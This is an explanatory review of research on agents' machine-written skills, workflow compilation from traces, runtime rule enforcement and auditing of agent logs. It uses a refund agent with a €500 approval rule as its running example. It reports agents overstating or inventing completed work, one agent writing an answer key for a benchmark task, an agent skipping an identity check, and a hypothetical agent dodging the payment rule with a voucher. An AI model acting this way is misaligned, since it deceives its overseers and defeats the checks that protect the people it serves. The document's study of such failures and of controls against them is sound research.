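An AI system can write useful procedures from its past runs, but not reliably. In one broad test, a quarter of these procedures made later work worse, and a language model that read them couldn't tell which were better.

After a month of refunds, the shop's agent could read its own traces, write down the procedure they seem to follow and save it as a skill. Researchers call this distilling a skill. It is process discovery done by a language model instead of an algorithm. The inductive miner uses only the order of activities, but a language model also reads the messages and tool calls, so it might notice that every approved refund was above €500. It might also find a pattern that isn't there, and two attempts at the same log can produce different procedures.

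The known risks of process discovery apply here too. If the agent learns only from claims that went smoothly, its skill won't cover how to reject one. If most of the month's claims were for lamps, the skill may require a photograph of the bulb from every customer. A skill that lists the steps without marking any as compulsory is too permissive, because the agent can skip approval. And a skill that was correct in May becomes outdated when the shop changes its limit or its payment software.

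### Skills written before the task

The worst results come from skills that agents wrote before doing the work, with no past runs to learn from. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. People wrote or selected skills for each task, and these had to offer expertise for a whole class of problems rather than the solution to one. Agents attempted each task three times with the skills and three times without, in otherwise identical conditions, and a fixed program checked the output.

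Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In one task, agents had to use river records to identify stations at risk of flooding. They passed 1.9% of the time without a skill and 68.5% with one that named the standard statistical method.

For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also tested skills that the agents wrote for themselves. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. These are the pass rates:

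| Set-up | No skill | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

Each set-up was missing three to eight of the 261 self-written runs, which could explain at most about three points of the loss.

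To find out what went wrong, the researchers read a dozen runs, mostly ones with extreme differences between the conditions. They found three causes:

- **The agent ignored the skills.** In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex or Gemini CLI, the second session never looked at them.
- **Writing the skills got in the way of the task.** Claude Code did both jobs within one trial. In a task to export a 3D model, it made a correct file while preparing the skill, but put it in a temporary folder because it had instructions not to solve the task. The trial ended while it was still writing the skill.
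- **The skills contained confident mistakes.** In a task to calculate an object's mass from a scan, the skill stated that the measurements were in millimetres and supplied a script to convert them. Both runs used the script and gave an answer that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The researchers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading too, so this example is weaker than it looks.

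Only the last cause concerns the skills' content, so the results are good evidence against this way of producing and using skills, but they don't show that the text itself caused the drop of 8 to 12 points. The clearest success was also misleading, because the agent had written an answer key for one task, listing the exact components to repair and the items the checking program would inspect.

Even curated skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes by steering the agent away from a simpler method that worked. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points on average, compared with about 20 for those with short or medium-length documentation. The researchers chose high-quality skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their scale, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills, so ordinary skills written by people would probably help less.

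### Skills distilled from runs

In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that attempts a task and then writes a skill from the run. If the skill includes code with tests, the tests must pass before the agent can store it. On SkillsBench tasks, using GPT-5.5, the agent scored 85.2% with its own skills and 81.2% with skills written by people.

That comparison covers only the 47 of 75 tasks for which the agent produced a usable skill. The scores for the other 28 tasks below follow from the averages that Lin and colleagues report:

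| Condition | 47 tasks with a self-written skill | Other 28 tasks | All 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 74.9% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Self-written skills | 85.2% | no skill, scored as 0% | 53.4% |
| Skills written by people | 81.2% | about 24% | 59.7% |

Because the agent learned only from its successes, it wrote skills only for tasks it could already do at least some of the time. Skills written by people also helped with tasks the agent had never managed alone, which is why they work better overall.

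The researchers also tested each skill on the same task that had produced it. On a cruise control design task, the skill recorded the file format that the checking program required, and the agent went from passing two runs in five to passing all five. This is useful if the same task recurs, but it is little evidence that the skill would help on similar tasks. On a second benchmark with 100 task instances, self-written skills raised accuracy only from 43% to 48%, while skills written by people raised it to 72%.

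Reusing a skill can still save tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Writing a skill used about 364,000 tokens, and a typical run with the skill used 80,000 fewer than a run without it, so about five runs save as many tokens as writing the skill used.

Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, did test skills on new tasks. Their benchmark, AFTER, has 382 workplace tasks from six technology jobs. Five systems started from handcrafted skills for PDF files, spreadsheets and presentations, and revised them using traces of past runs. Each system did this once with narrow experience (n = 1 in the paper's notation) and once with more diverse experience (n = 5). The table gives the change in the share of tests passed, in percentage points, compared with the handcrafted skills:

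| System | Narrow: practice tasks | Narrow: new tasks | Diverse: practice tasks | Diverse: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | −1.7 | +0.4 | −2.5 | +8.3 |
| Hermes | +3.6 | −1.4 | +3.7 | +18.0 |
| Memento | −12.7 | +0.1 | +3.8 | +2.0 |
| MemP | +13.9 | +2.5 | +7.3 | 0.0 |
| EvoSkill | +14.9 | −2.7 | −5.7 | −3.9 |

With narrow experience, MemP and EvoSkill gained about 14 points on the tasks they had practised but barely improved, or got worse, on new ones. Practice scores alone would not have shown this overfitting. Diverse experience raised scores on new tasks by about five points on average, with nearly all of the gain coming from two of the systems.

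A skill can also overfit to one kind of job. When the researchers revised the PDF skill on project managers' tasks, results on those tasks improved by 11.7 points. When they revised it on data scientists' tasks, results on those tasks improved by 6.2 points. Using either version for the other job lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 points, because one group mainly summarises documents and the other extracts data from them.

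AFTER also includes skills that a language model drafted as general reference texts, without using any past runs. Belikova and colleagues tested these on 13 models and give detailed results for the four jobs where skills mattered most. The machine-written skills beat the handcrafted ones in 37 of 52 comparisons, although in ten cases the model did worse with them than with no skill. This looks much better than the SkillsBench result, but in this test the researchers put the skill directly into the model's prompt, so the model couldn't overlook it, and writing the skill took no time away from the task.

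### Testing a skill before keeping it

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly tests and revises its skills. An agent runs the task with the current skill, reads the traces to work out why runs failed, writes one or two new versions and tests them. A separate reviewer, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, rejects versions that change nothing important, that are unusable, or that the agent never loads. The agent, which has no access to the scoring, then chooses which version to develop further, with at most four new versions per skill.

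The same system also revises its own instructions for improving skills. All the methods below used GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks:

| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Plain self-written skills | 42.9% |
| No skill | 45.5% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier system that also revises skills after trial runs | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with revised instructions | 60.7% |

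Plain self-written skills again did slightly worse than no skills at all. Skill∞ had most of its advantage even with its original instructions, so the testing and revising seem to matter more than the system's improvements to itself.

Skill∞ did not score highest in every domain. In cybersecurity it scored 51.4%, compared with 68.6% for skills written by people, and in finance it scored 26.7%, slightly below the score with no skill. Each skill also covered only one benchmark task, so the results provide little evidence that Skill∞ can write a procedure for a whole class of work. Improving one skill used 8.7 million input tokens on average.

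The method needs a program that can reliably score the results. SkillsBench supplies one for every task, but the shop has no program that can determine whether a dented box counts as damaged goods. If the scoring program wrongly applied the €500 limit to each item, the system would keep revising the skill until the skill consistently made the same mistake.

### Is feedback from real outcomes enough?

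These studies suggest that a machine-written skill works when real outcomes have shaped it. The general texts in AFTER don't fit this explanation well, since they often helped without feedback from outcomes. A larger study also shows that knowing the outcomes isn't enough to produce a skill that works.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, had six models attempt tasks in five areas, including spreadsheets, web search and software repair, and recorded which runs succeeded. Five of the models then each distilled every model's runs into skills, and each of the six attempted new tasks using the skills distilled from its own runs. This gave 150 combinations of area, model and skill writer.

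The skill improved results in about 75% of the combinations and lowered them in 25%. The effects ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 14.7. In the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, 47% of the skills lowered results. The 25 combinations in which a model distilled its own runs are the most similar to the refund agent. The skill lowered results in five of these, and the average gain was about 2.4 points.

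Huang and colleagues did not compare their skills with ones written without outcome feedback, so they can't say how much the feedback helped. But they used their skills without testing them first, whereas Skill∞ tested each new version before keeping it. Outcomes may be more useful for rejecting bad skills than for writing good ones, although no experiment here compares the two uses directly.

The quality of the skills also depended on the mix of successful and failed runs. Skills distilled only from failed runs were consistently the worst. Mostly successful runs produced the best skills for spreadsheets and software repair, but in ALFWorld the best skills came from mostly failed runs, which revealed invalid actions and dead ends. A refund agent that never studied a failed claim would miss this information.

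Reading a skill was a poor way to judge how well it would work. GPT-5.4 read pairs of skills and predicted which would work better. It was right 46% of the time, which is about chance. When the results differed by at least five points, it was right only 16% of the time, so it seems to have preferred skills that sounded good but worked badly.

GPT-5.4 improved to 74% when it had three criteria to look for: a description of how the work can fail, specific actions to take, and a list of risky actions to avoid. The researchers had derived these criteria from pairs in the same experiment, so 74% is probably too high. Telling skill writers to follow the criteria improved results in all nine combinations tested, by 1.55 points on average, which is stronger evidence for the criteria.

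### Compiling traces into a workflow

A skill in ordinary language leaves the agent to interpret it on every run. El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, instead turn traces into a workflow that software can mostly execute without a model. A language model does the conversion by following written instructions:

1. It groups runs that pursue the same goal.
2. It removes noise by comparing the inputs to repeated calls. Several attempts at the same search are retries, but one search for each song on a list is real work.
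3. It looks for dependencies. If the payment call uses a reference number that only the order check could have supplied, the check has to come first. If the number could have come from somewhere else, the model marks the link as suspected and doesn't enforce the order.
4. It labels each input as a constant, something the user provides, a copied result, a fixed transformation of a result, or a decision that still needs a language model.
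5. It produces the workflow, or refuses if the traces don't settle something on which an irreversible action depends.

Following the data in this way avoids a weakness of directly-follows graphs, which treat any two neighbouring steps as linked. A simple program based on the rule in step 3 found 94% of 15,775 known dependencies in travel-booking dialogues, and 93% of the links it reported were right. Linking every pair of consecutive calls found 91% of the dependencies, but only 58% of the links it reported were right. The comparison somewhat favours the new rule, because its program also had information about which calls shared a value.

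The rule could still drop the manager's approval step. If the approval tool returns only "yes", the payment call doesn't use any value from it, so nothing in the data requires approval to come before payment. The compiler has a category for steps that a policy requires, but it would have to classify the approval as one.

El Yadouni and Li compiled two of the 56 recurring scenarios in a simulated set of phone apps into workflows. For requesting money from a friend, three runs had used 34 calls, and the workflow needed 11. They then built the workflow from two runs at a time and tried it on the third. It passed 15 of 21 tests, including every test in two of the three trials. In the other trial, it could find the friend only by a method neither source run had used, so it stopped without requesting any money.

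In the second scenario, the traces didn't show whether the user wanted to add songs to a playlist or remove them, and the compiler refused to produce a workflow. Both refusals are reassuring, but two scenarios are too few to measure how often the method succeeds. The researchers also translated the money workflow into simulator calls by hand and wrote the rules that read the user's request, so the compiler wasn't solely responsible for the 15 passes.

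An earlier claim that the money workflow needed two methods of finding the friend was withdrawn after further tests showed that one of the two was enough for all three runs. Traces record which method an agent used, but not which others would have worked.

### Turning traces into a state machine

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use a simpler method to describe agents' behaviour. An ordinary program, with no language model, does the following:

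1. It reduces each message or tool call to the name of an activity.
2. It arranges the runs in a tree, in which runs share a branch until their activities differ.
3. It merges all the points in the tree that follow the same activity.
4. It removes any transition that occurred only once, unless there is no other way to continue.

The result is a directly-follows graph in the form of a state machine, with one state for each activity plus a starting state, so the shop's log would produce six states. Like the graph, the machine would allow a second payment. It would also accept a run that stops at any point.

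On 12 public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states and could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out runs. They also rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled runs in the eight datasets tested. They detected missing steps less reliably, rejecting between 61% and 98% of runs with one activity deleted, depending on the dataset. Skipping an approval is a deletion of this kind, and the shop's machine would accept C, E, P, N.

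How well a run fitted the machine didn't predict whether the run succeeded. Cho and colleagues predicted success better from details such as how often a run visited each state and how unusual its transitions were. On the best dataset, a predictor using them ranked a failed run above a successful one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Learning only from successes was slightly worse here too. A model predicted an agent's next action correctly 50.3% of the time when given a machine built from successful runs, and 52.2% when the machine was built from all runs.

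#### Are these easier to inspect than text?

The main experiments in both studies measured accuracy, not how well people could find faults, so we can only judge any advantage for inspection from the form of the resulting procedures. A state machine makes some questions easy to answer. For example, a reviewer or a simple program can check whether any path through the refund process reaches payment (P) without approval (A). If the process is written as a page of instructions, the answer may depend on how the agent interprets "normally" or "where appropriate".

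For each dependency it enforces, TraceCompiler also records the value, the call that supplied it, the call that used it and the other sources TraceCompiler ruled out. A reviewer can check this evidence against the original trace, whereas an ordinary skill rarely shows where its instructions came from.

But a machine made only of activity names can't represent the €500 limit or the manager's reason for wanting to approve large refunds. An agent facing an unusual claim needs that information, and so does a reviewer deciding whether the rule is right. The shop would probably need both a diagram of the steps and a short text that explains them.

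### Checks before reuse

The most basic check is to try the procedure on tasks that weren't used to write it. A random sample may miss rare cases, so the tester should deliberately include claims like the one for two €300 lamps, and some that the shop should refuse.

A test of a procedure, or skill, should include runs where the agent attempts the same tasks without it, several times each, because a plausible skill can make the agent perform worse. The tester has to confirm that the agent loaded the skill, since the agents in SkillsBench often didn't. The comparison should also count the approvals the agent skipped, because the success rate may not reflect them.

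A skill that passes can still go out of date. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from moving skills between models and harnesses rather than from tracking one skill over time. It suggests that changing the model matters. In one harness, SkillsBench's curated skills added 11.1 points to Claude Opus 4.7's score but 8.4 to the newer Opus 4.8's. Huang and colleagues gave six models the same spreadsheet skill, distilled from the weakest model's runs. The skill helped some of them but lowered GPT-5.4's score by two points. The harness matters too, since SkillsBench's curated skills added 18.2 points to Opus 4.7's score in Claude Code.

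Checking whether new runs still fit an old model of the process may not reveal such changes. Cho and colleagues built one state machine from the runs of four AI models, and it fitted each model's runs perfectly. Yet their failure predictor's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.79 when they applied it to an AI model whose runs it hadn't been trained on.

A change in a tool can do more damage than a change of model. If the payment service switches to amounts in cents, a stored script that sends "620" will refund €6.20 instead of €620, and the trace will still show C, E, A, P, N. The shop should therefore store the test claims with the skill, along with the model, tool versions and refund rule in use when it passed, and rerun the tests whenever one of these changes.

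## Can rules be enforced while an agent works?

Software can enforce a rule while an agent works if a single step can break the rule. The harness runs every tool call for the model, so it can first check each call against the rules and refuse to run any that break them. A check at the moment of payment can stop the agent from paying €620 of the shop's money without approval, whereas conformance checking after the run can only detect the payment.

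### Which rules a check can enforce

The checker adds the proposed call to the trace so far and tests whether the longer trace breaks a rule in a way that no later step could repair. An unapproved payment above €500 does, because approval afterwards comes too late, but a missing notification doesn't, because the agent could still send one in the next step.

| Rule | When a check can find it broken |
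|---|---|
| No payment above €500 before approval | when the agent tries to pay |
| At most one payment per claim | when the agent tries to pay again |
| A notification within two steps of each payment | when the agent tries to use the second step for something else |
| Every customer is eventually notified | when the run ends |

A deadline therefore makes the notification rule enforceable. The harness could also block the agent from ending the run until it has notified the customer, though that wouldn't help if the agent crashed.

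The checker also needs to know how much the shop has already paid on a claim. To catch two €300 payments for the broken lamps, it has to add the proposed payment to that amount. If two sub-agents try to pay at the same moment, each check could miss the other payment, so the harness has to handle them one at a time. The agent must also have no way to pay without going through the checker.

### AgentLTL

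The rule language in *AgentLTL* has three parts. Basic statements describe tool calls: whether the agent called a tool, with what inputs, how often and with what result. Temporal logic adds the order of events. Quantifiers ("for every", "for some") apply a rule to each payment, file or other item in the trace. In ordinary notation, the approval rule could be:

for every payment *p* above €500: (¬pay(*p*) U approved(*p*)) ∨ G ¬pay(*p*)

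Here approved(*p*) means the approval tool returned "yes" for that payment, so a request the manager hasn't answered doesn't count as approval. Users can add their own functions, such as one that totals the payments on a claim.

Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a run is:

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules)

Suppose the approval rule has a weight of 4, the single-payment rule 3 and the notification rule 1. An agent that skips only the approval scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, and one that skips only the notification scores 0.875. As with weighted trace alignment, somebody has to choose the weights, and an agent can break the most important rule and still score 0.5.

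#### Blocking, warning and stopping

The researchers tested enforcement on 12 workflow patterns, such as loops, branches and lists in which every item needs processing. The tools did simple arithmetic under names like "tool_a", so a model couldn't guess the procedure from the names. In one pattern, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results. Correct runs took between 2 and 50 calls. Seven models each attempted every pattern six times at five levels of difficulty, which made 360 runs per model in each of three settings:

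- **No enforcement:** a program scores the run afterwards.
- **Block and warn:** the harness refuses a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but runs the call if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged.
- **Block and stop:** the harness refuses the call, and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

These are the average compliance scores:

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Block and stop |
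|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning raised compliance for five of the seven models and raised the share of right answers by 1.9 percentage points on average. The two models that got worse had complied best without enforcement. According to the paper's text, stopping the run was the worst setting for four models, but its table shows this for only three. Stopping was still better than no enforcement for the other four models.

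The low scores for stopping partly reflect unfinished work, because a run that ends early breaks every rule that requires a later step. For the shop, a run that stops before an unapproved payment is a good result, even if the customer has to wait for a message. Under block and warn, the agent could pay €620 without approval by making the same call twice. Agents in the experiment rarely repeated a blocked call, but a limit on payments shouldn't depend on that. The researchers didn't test the system's stricter level, which ends the run at the first violation. Stopping can also do harm, for example by leaving a transaction half finished.

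The researchers generated the rules for each task from a correct run, so the checker had an unusually complete description of the right procedure. A shop with three or four rules couldn't give its agent nearly as much guidance.

Without enforcement, the models most often broke rules about the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks for these rules. Some of these violations may be harmless, since models sometimes sent several calls at once instead of one after another. Qwen3-Next-80B complied better overall but was right only 43% of the time. Neither a compliance score nor a check of the result can therefore replace the other.

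#### Training on the score

The compliance score can also serve as a reward in training. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this way on 300 simpler tasks. On the full benchmark, its compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its share of right answers from 13% to 57%, while its average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1.

The model also improved on tasks unlike those in its training. On two patterns left out of training, right answers rose from 8% to 46% and compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. With unfamiliar tool names, right answers rose from 23% to 62%. Each of these sets had only 39 tasks. Compliance made up half of the reward, and the rest came from right answers and similarity to a correct run, so the gains may not all be due to rewarding compliance. Even after training, the model never solved the pattern that combined nested loops with branching.

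Training makes violations less likely but can't rule them out, so an approval limit would still need a check. Training on the per-item version of the €500 rule would also make a model follow the wrong rule more reliably.

#### Checking an answer against tool outputs

Another rule requires every name, file path and number in the agent's final answer to appear in some tool output. If the refund agent writes "we have refunded €620", the figure must come from a record it looked up or a payment it made.

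The researchers tested this rule on 1,917 runs in which three models answered questions about where to find a function or class in public software projects. For the two larger models, about half the answers were right under ordinary instructions, but none of the right answers passed the check. The researchers think the models were recalling these well-known projects from training. Right answers were rarer for less popular projects, which fits that explanation, though those projects may also have differed in size and complexity.

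Telling the models to answer only from evidence or refuse increased the number of passes. Most of the extra passes from the larger models were refusals, which pass because they contain nothing to check.

An AI judge that read the whole trace agreed with the check on 77.6% of runs, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. The judge found 6.4% of answers supported, while 20.9% passed the check. The researchers conclude that the judge treated passing the check as necessary but not sufficient. Their figures don't fit this conclusion, because they imply that about three in five of the answers the judge accepted had failed the check.

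A pass is also limited evidence. The figure €620 would appear in the order record even if the agent never made the payment.

### Rules that a model extracts

The AgentLTL researchers expect experts to write the rules in practice, and they did not study what happens when the experts make mistakes. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used a language model instead. Their system, AgentPex, extracts explicit rules, such as "make only one tool call at a time", from an agent's instructions. AI judges then compare finished runs with these rules. AgentPex doesn't block anything, but a checker could enforce some of the rules it extracts.

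They tested it on 424 runs by customer service agents for airlines, shops and phone companies, using three models that are now old. Their checks of its accuracy were small:

- People examined 13 violations that it had flagged, and all 13 were real. With so few cases, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%.
- Nine of ten extracted rules faithfully reflected the instructions. The tenth left out a condition that limited when it applied.
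- The extracted rules covered nine of ten sampled passages from the instructions. The missing one was about formatting.

AgentPex's score for rules about the agent's messages was a weak guide to whether the task succeeded. It ranked a failed run below a successful one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of 58 runs in which it achieved a perfect outcome. The most common violation was sending the customer a message together with a tool call, which often makes no difference to the outcome. In seven instances, another model, o4-mini, committed a much more serious violation by changing a customer's account without a required identity check. The researchers warn that developers who receive alerts for both kinds of violation will soon stop paying attention.

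The rule with the missing condition shows why machine-written rules need checking too. If the model extracts the manager's rule without "above €500", the checker will block every small refund, and the shop will notice within the day. If the model applies the limit to each item instead of the whole refund, nobody may notice, because every run will comply with the wrong rule.

A rule is shorter than a whole procedure, and one review covers every run that uses it. But AgentPex extracted 104 rules for the airline agent in just two of its categories, and a reviewer would have to notice if one of them was missing a condition.

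### Looking for unintended variation in logs

Rules written in advance cover only the problems somebody anticipated. An agent's log may reveal others, and the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) calls the search for them "agent log mining."

Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a calculator program 290 times on the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. One agent was supposed to break the sum into operations, another to calculate, and a manager to delegate without using any tools. They combined the tool calls from all the runs into an event log and applied process discovery. In most runs, the manager did some of the arithmetic itself. The calculating agent sometimes used a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the sum had none.

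To separate intended from unintended variation, the researchers looked at points where the runs took different paths and asked a language model whether the agents' instructions explained the difference. In one case they examined in detail, the calculating agent did the addition after a division in some runs, and the manager did it in others. The language model cited the instruction to add after dividing, which explains the order of the operations but not why the agent doing the addition varied. The researchers still had to recognise the problem themselves.

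They then gave the manager an empty list of tools, but it kept using some tools anyway. It stopped only after they also reworded the task and the manager's instructions. A check before each tool call could have blocked the manager's calls regardless of the wording.

Even 290 runs may be too few to reveal rare behaviour. Only 122 of them reached the point that Fournier and colleagues examined. If agents took some other path at that point 1% of the time, there would be a 29% chance of never seeing it in 122 runs.

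*COMPASS* (Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth, 2025) used process mining to improve an agent's instructions. The agent answered questions about semiconductor companies by searching a database, reading the entries it found and writing a query. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 69 questions. In runs the agent rated as failures, it more often wrote a query straight after searching, without reading the entries (14% compared with 9%).

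They added a description of allowed and restricted actions to the instructions, and these premature queries fell from 10% to 5%. A later version also told the agent to alternate between exploring the database and querying it. The table shows the average F1 score, where 1 means that the query returned exactly the right results. A "hop" is a link between entries that the agent had to follow:

| Instructions | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
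|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| With restricted actions | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| With alternating phases | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The new instructions helped with most questions but not the hardest ones, perhaps because the instructions made the agent more rigid. They made its results only slightly more consistent. The variation between runs fell for just 24 of the 69 questions.

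The agent's own ratings were an unreliable way to sort the runs. When its actions were restricted, it rated 65% of runs as successful, down from 69%, even though F1 scores rose for three of the four kinds of question.

### Why agents' logs are hard to mine

Business software usually records named activities such as "release order". An agent's log mixes messages, tool calls and results, so an analyst has to decide what counts as a case and as an activity. The preprint by Fournier and colleagues describes each agent as a case and each tool as an activity, which, taken literally, would merge the manager agent's calls from all 290 runs into one trace. The published version treats each run as a case and each combination of agent and tool as an activity.

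*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) sorts every step an agent takes into exploring, executing, planning or verifying. Reading a file counts as exploring, or as verifying if the agent has recently written to that file. The model labels its own planning steps. When Deng applied these categories to 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, planning made up 0% of the steps. SWE-agent has to issue a command on every turn, so no step could count as planning, however much the model had planned.

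Conversations are harder still, because they contain no ready-made activity names. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads all the conversations, creates a list of activities and assigns one to each turn. If it labeled both the customer's agreement and the manager's approval "confirm", a workflow model discovered from those labels could hide a missing approval.

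Repeated cases are also rare in ordinary work. Fournier's and Dorsch's teams created them by running the same inputs repeatedly, but a coding agent may never receive the same request twice. *AgentTrails* (2026) adds that agents' runs vary by chance and that their logs rarely record which steps depended on which.

Running an agent repeatedly doesn't show which behaviour is right. In an example from *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), an agent decided whether to give people access to a system. In 58 runs, it proposed allowing access unless the person was both unauthorised and untrusted, and in 37 it apologised and refused. The data included no correct answers, so the user had to say which result was desirable.

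### Who wrote the record?

A log can contain the agent's own account, the harness's record of tool calls, and another system's record of their effects. The agent's account is the least reliable.

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts and invited 20 researchers to look for weaknesses. One researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its email software and reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. A harness record would have shown that the reset command ran, but only the provider's records could show whether the email still existed.

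*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes less dramatic cases. Overstated success was the most common problem, accounting for 235 claims (69.3%). In one case, an agent raised a program's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every finding. But the page explicitly requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect. In another, an agent uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported that it was done.

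Sometimes an agent reports work it never did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 user reports (10.3%) in which an agent misrepresented its actions. One user found that an agent hadn't updated one of 15 files, although it said it had. People tend to post about problems, so these figures don't show how often agents do this in general.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues' broader study of 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes in which the agent was at odds with its developer. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, most episodes in that study made extra work for developers and reduced their trust but did no damage.

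An enforcement rule should therefore rely on records the agent can't write. For the refund agent, the approval should come from the manager's account, and the payment service should confirm the payment. The agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues could edit their own memory and operating instructions. If the €500 rule were stored there, an agent could change it before paying.

### Freedom within a frame

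The manifesto by Calvanese and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of frame within which an agent could act freely. Operational frames describe how to do the work, and normative frames describe what is required, allowed or forbidden. In one of the manifesto's examples, an agent rejects late student assignments. An operational frame might specify that it looks up the student, records the details and sends an email. A normative frame might only forbid it from deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student, so the agent could choose its own steps and their order.

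The best argument for normative frames is that nobody can plan for every case. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa point out in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) that a system with predefined decisions may have to stop or ask a person when something unforeseen happens. With a normative frame, a refund agent whose customer can't upload a photograph could ask for a video or contact the courier, but it still couldn't pay €620 without approval. A frame can also restrict an agent's access to what its part of the work requires, which limits the damage if somebody manipulates the agent.

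Calvanese and colleagues suggest that an organisation could turn an overall spending limit into local rules for individual agents. Some part of the system would still have to track the agents' combined spending.

The main objection is that in open-ended work, an agent can find actions that its frame doesn't yet cover. Suppose the manager is away and the checker blocks a €620 payment. The agent could send the customer a €620 gift voucher instead, which defeats the rule's purpose without breaking it. The shop could add vouchers to the rule, but the agent might then offer a discount code. Allowing only approved actions would prevent this, but the agent would again have to stop whenever it met something new. The manifesto warns that overly rigid guardrails limit agents' ability to adapt. AgentLTL doesn't solve the problem either, because its rules stay the same throughout a run.

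The manifesto suggests that when an agent's adaptations repeatedly work well, they could be added to the process model and so to the frame. This would help keep the frame current, but it could also turn a workaround into official policy. For example, vouchers might appear to work because every customer who received one was satisfied. A person would still have to decide whether to allow them, and the manifesto leaves open when and how people should review such changes. It is a research agenda with no experiments, so it doesn't show that frames work better than fixed procedures.

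Frames are most convincing when a few known actions can do most of the harm, as with payments. They are much weaker for an agent that can run any command on a computer, because the same tool can read a file, delete it or send it to a stranger.

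## How can people audit a procedure that a machine wrote?

Having people read and approve a machine-written procedure is a weak check, because they accept many faulty ones. Asking people what should happen in particular cases seems to work better, though the direct evidence comes from one small study. An auditor also needs reliable records of what the agent did, and the authority to stop it.

### What people notice when they review

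*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who worked through six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card or booking a flight, with an agent based on GPT-3.5. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three had faults. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

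All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Their trust matched the plan's quality 75 to 97% of the time for tasks with sound plans, depending on the task and the group, but only 3 to 27% of the time for tasks with faulty plans. Most people evidently trusted whatever plan they saw, and those who could edit the plans judged them no more accurately.

Editing also had mixed effects on task success. One faulty plan put two currency transactions into a single step, although the agent could take only one action per step. The agent never completed both transactions with the original plan, and completed them in only 10 to 13% of cases when people could edit it. In an alarm-setting task where the plan was already sound, editing lowered the success rate from around 90% to around 80%.

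Correcting the agent while it worked helped more consistently. In a trip-planning task, the agent often chose an itinerary that contradicted the request. When people could step in, the success rate rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, which is still poor. This fits the argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people have to supervise agents during the work, because reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch errors.

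GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the faults in a current model's plans may be harder to see. Asking the model to improve its plan may not help the reviewer. A preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found signs that this raises people's trust without making them significantly better at judging the plan.

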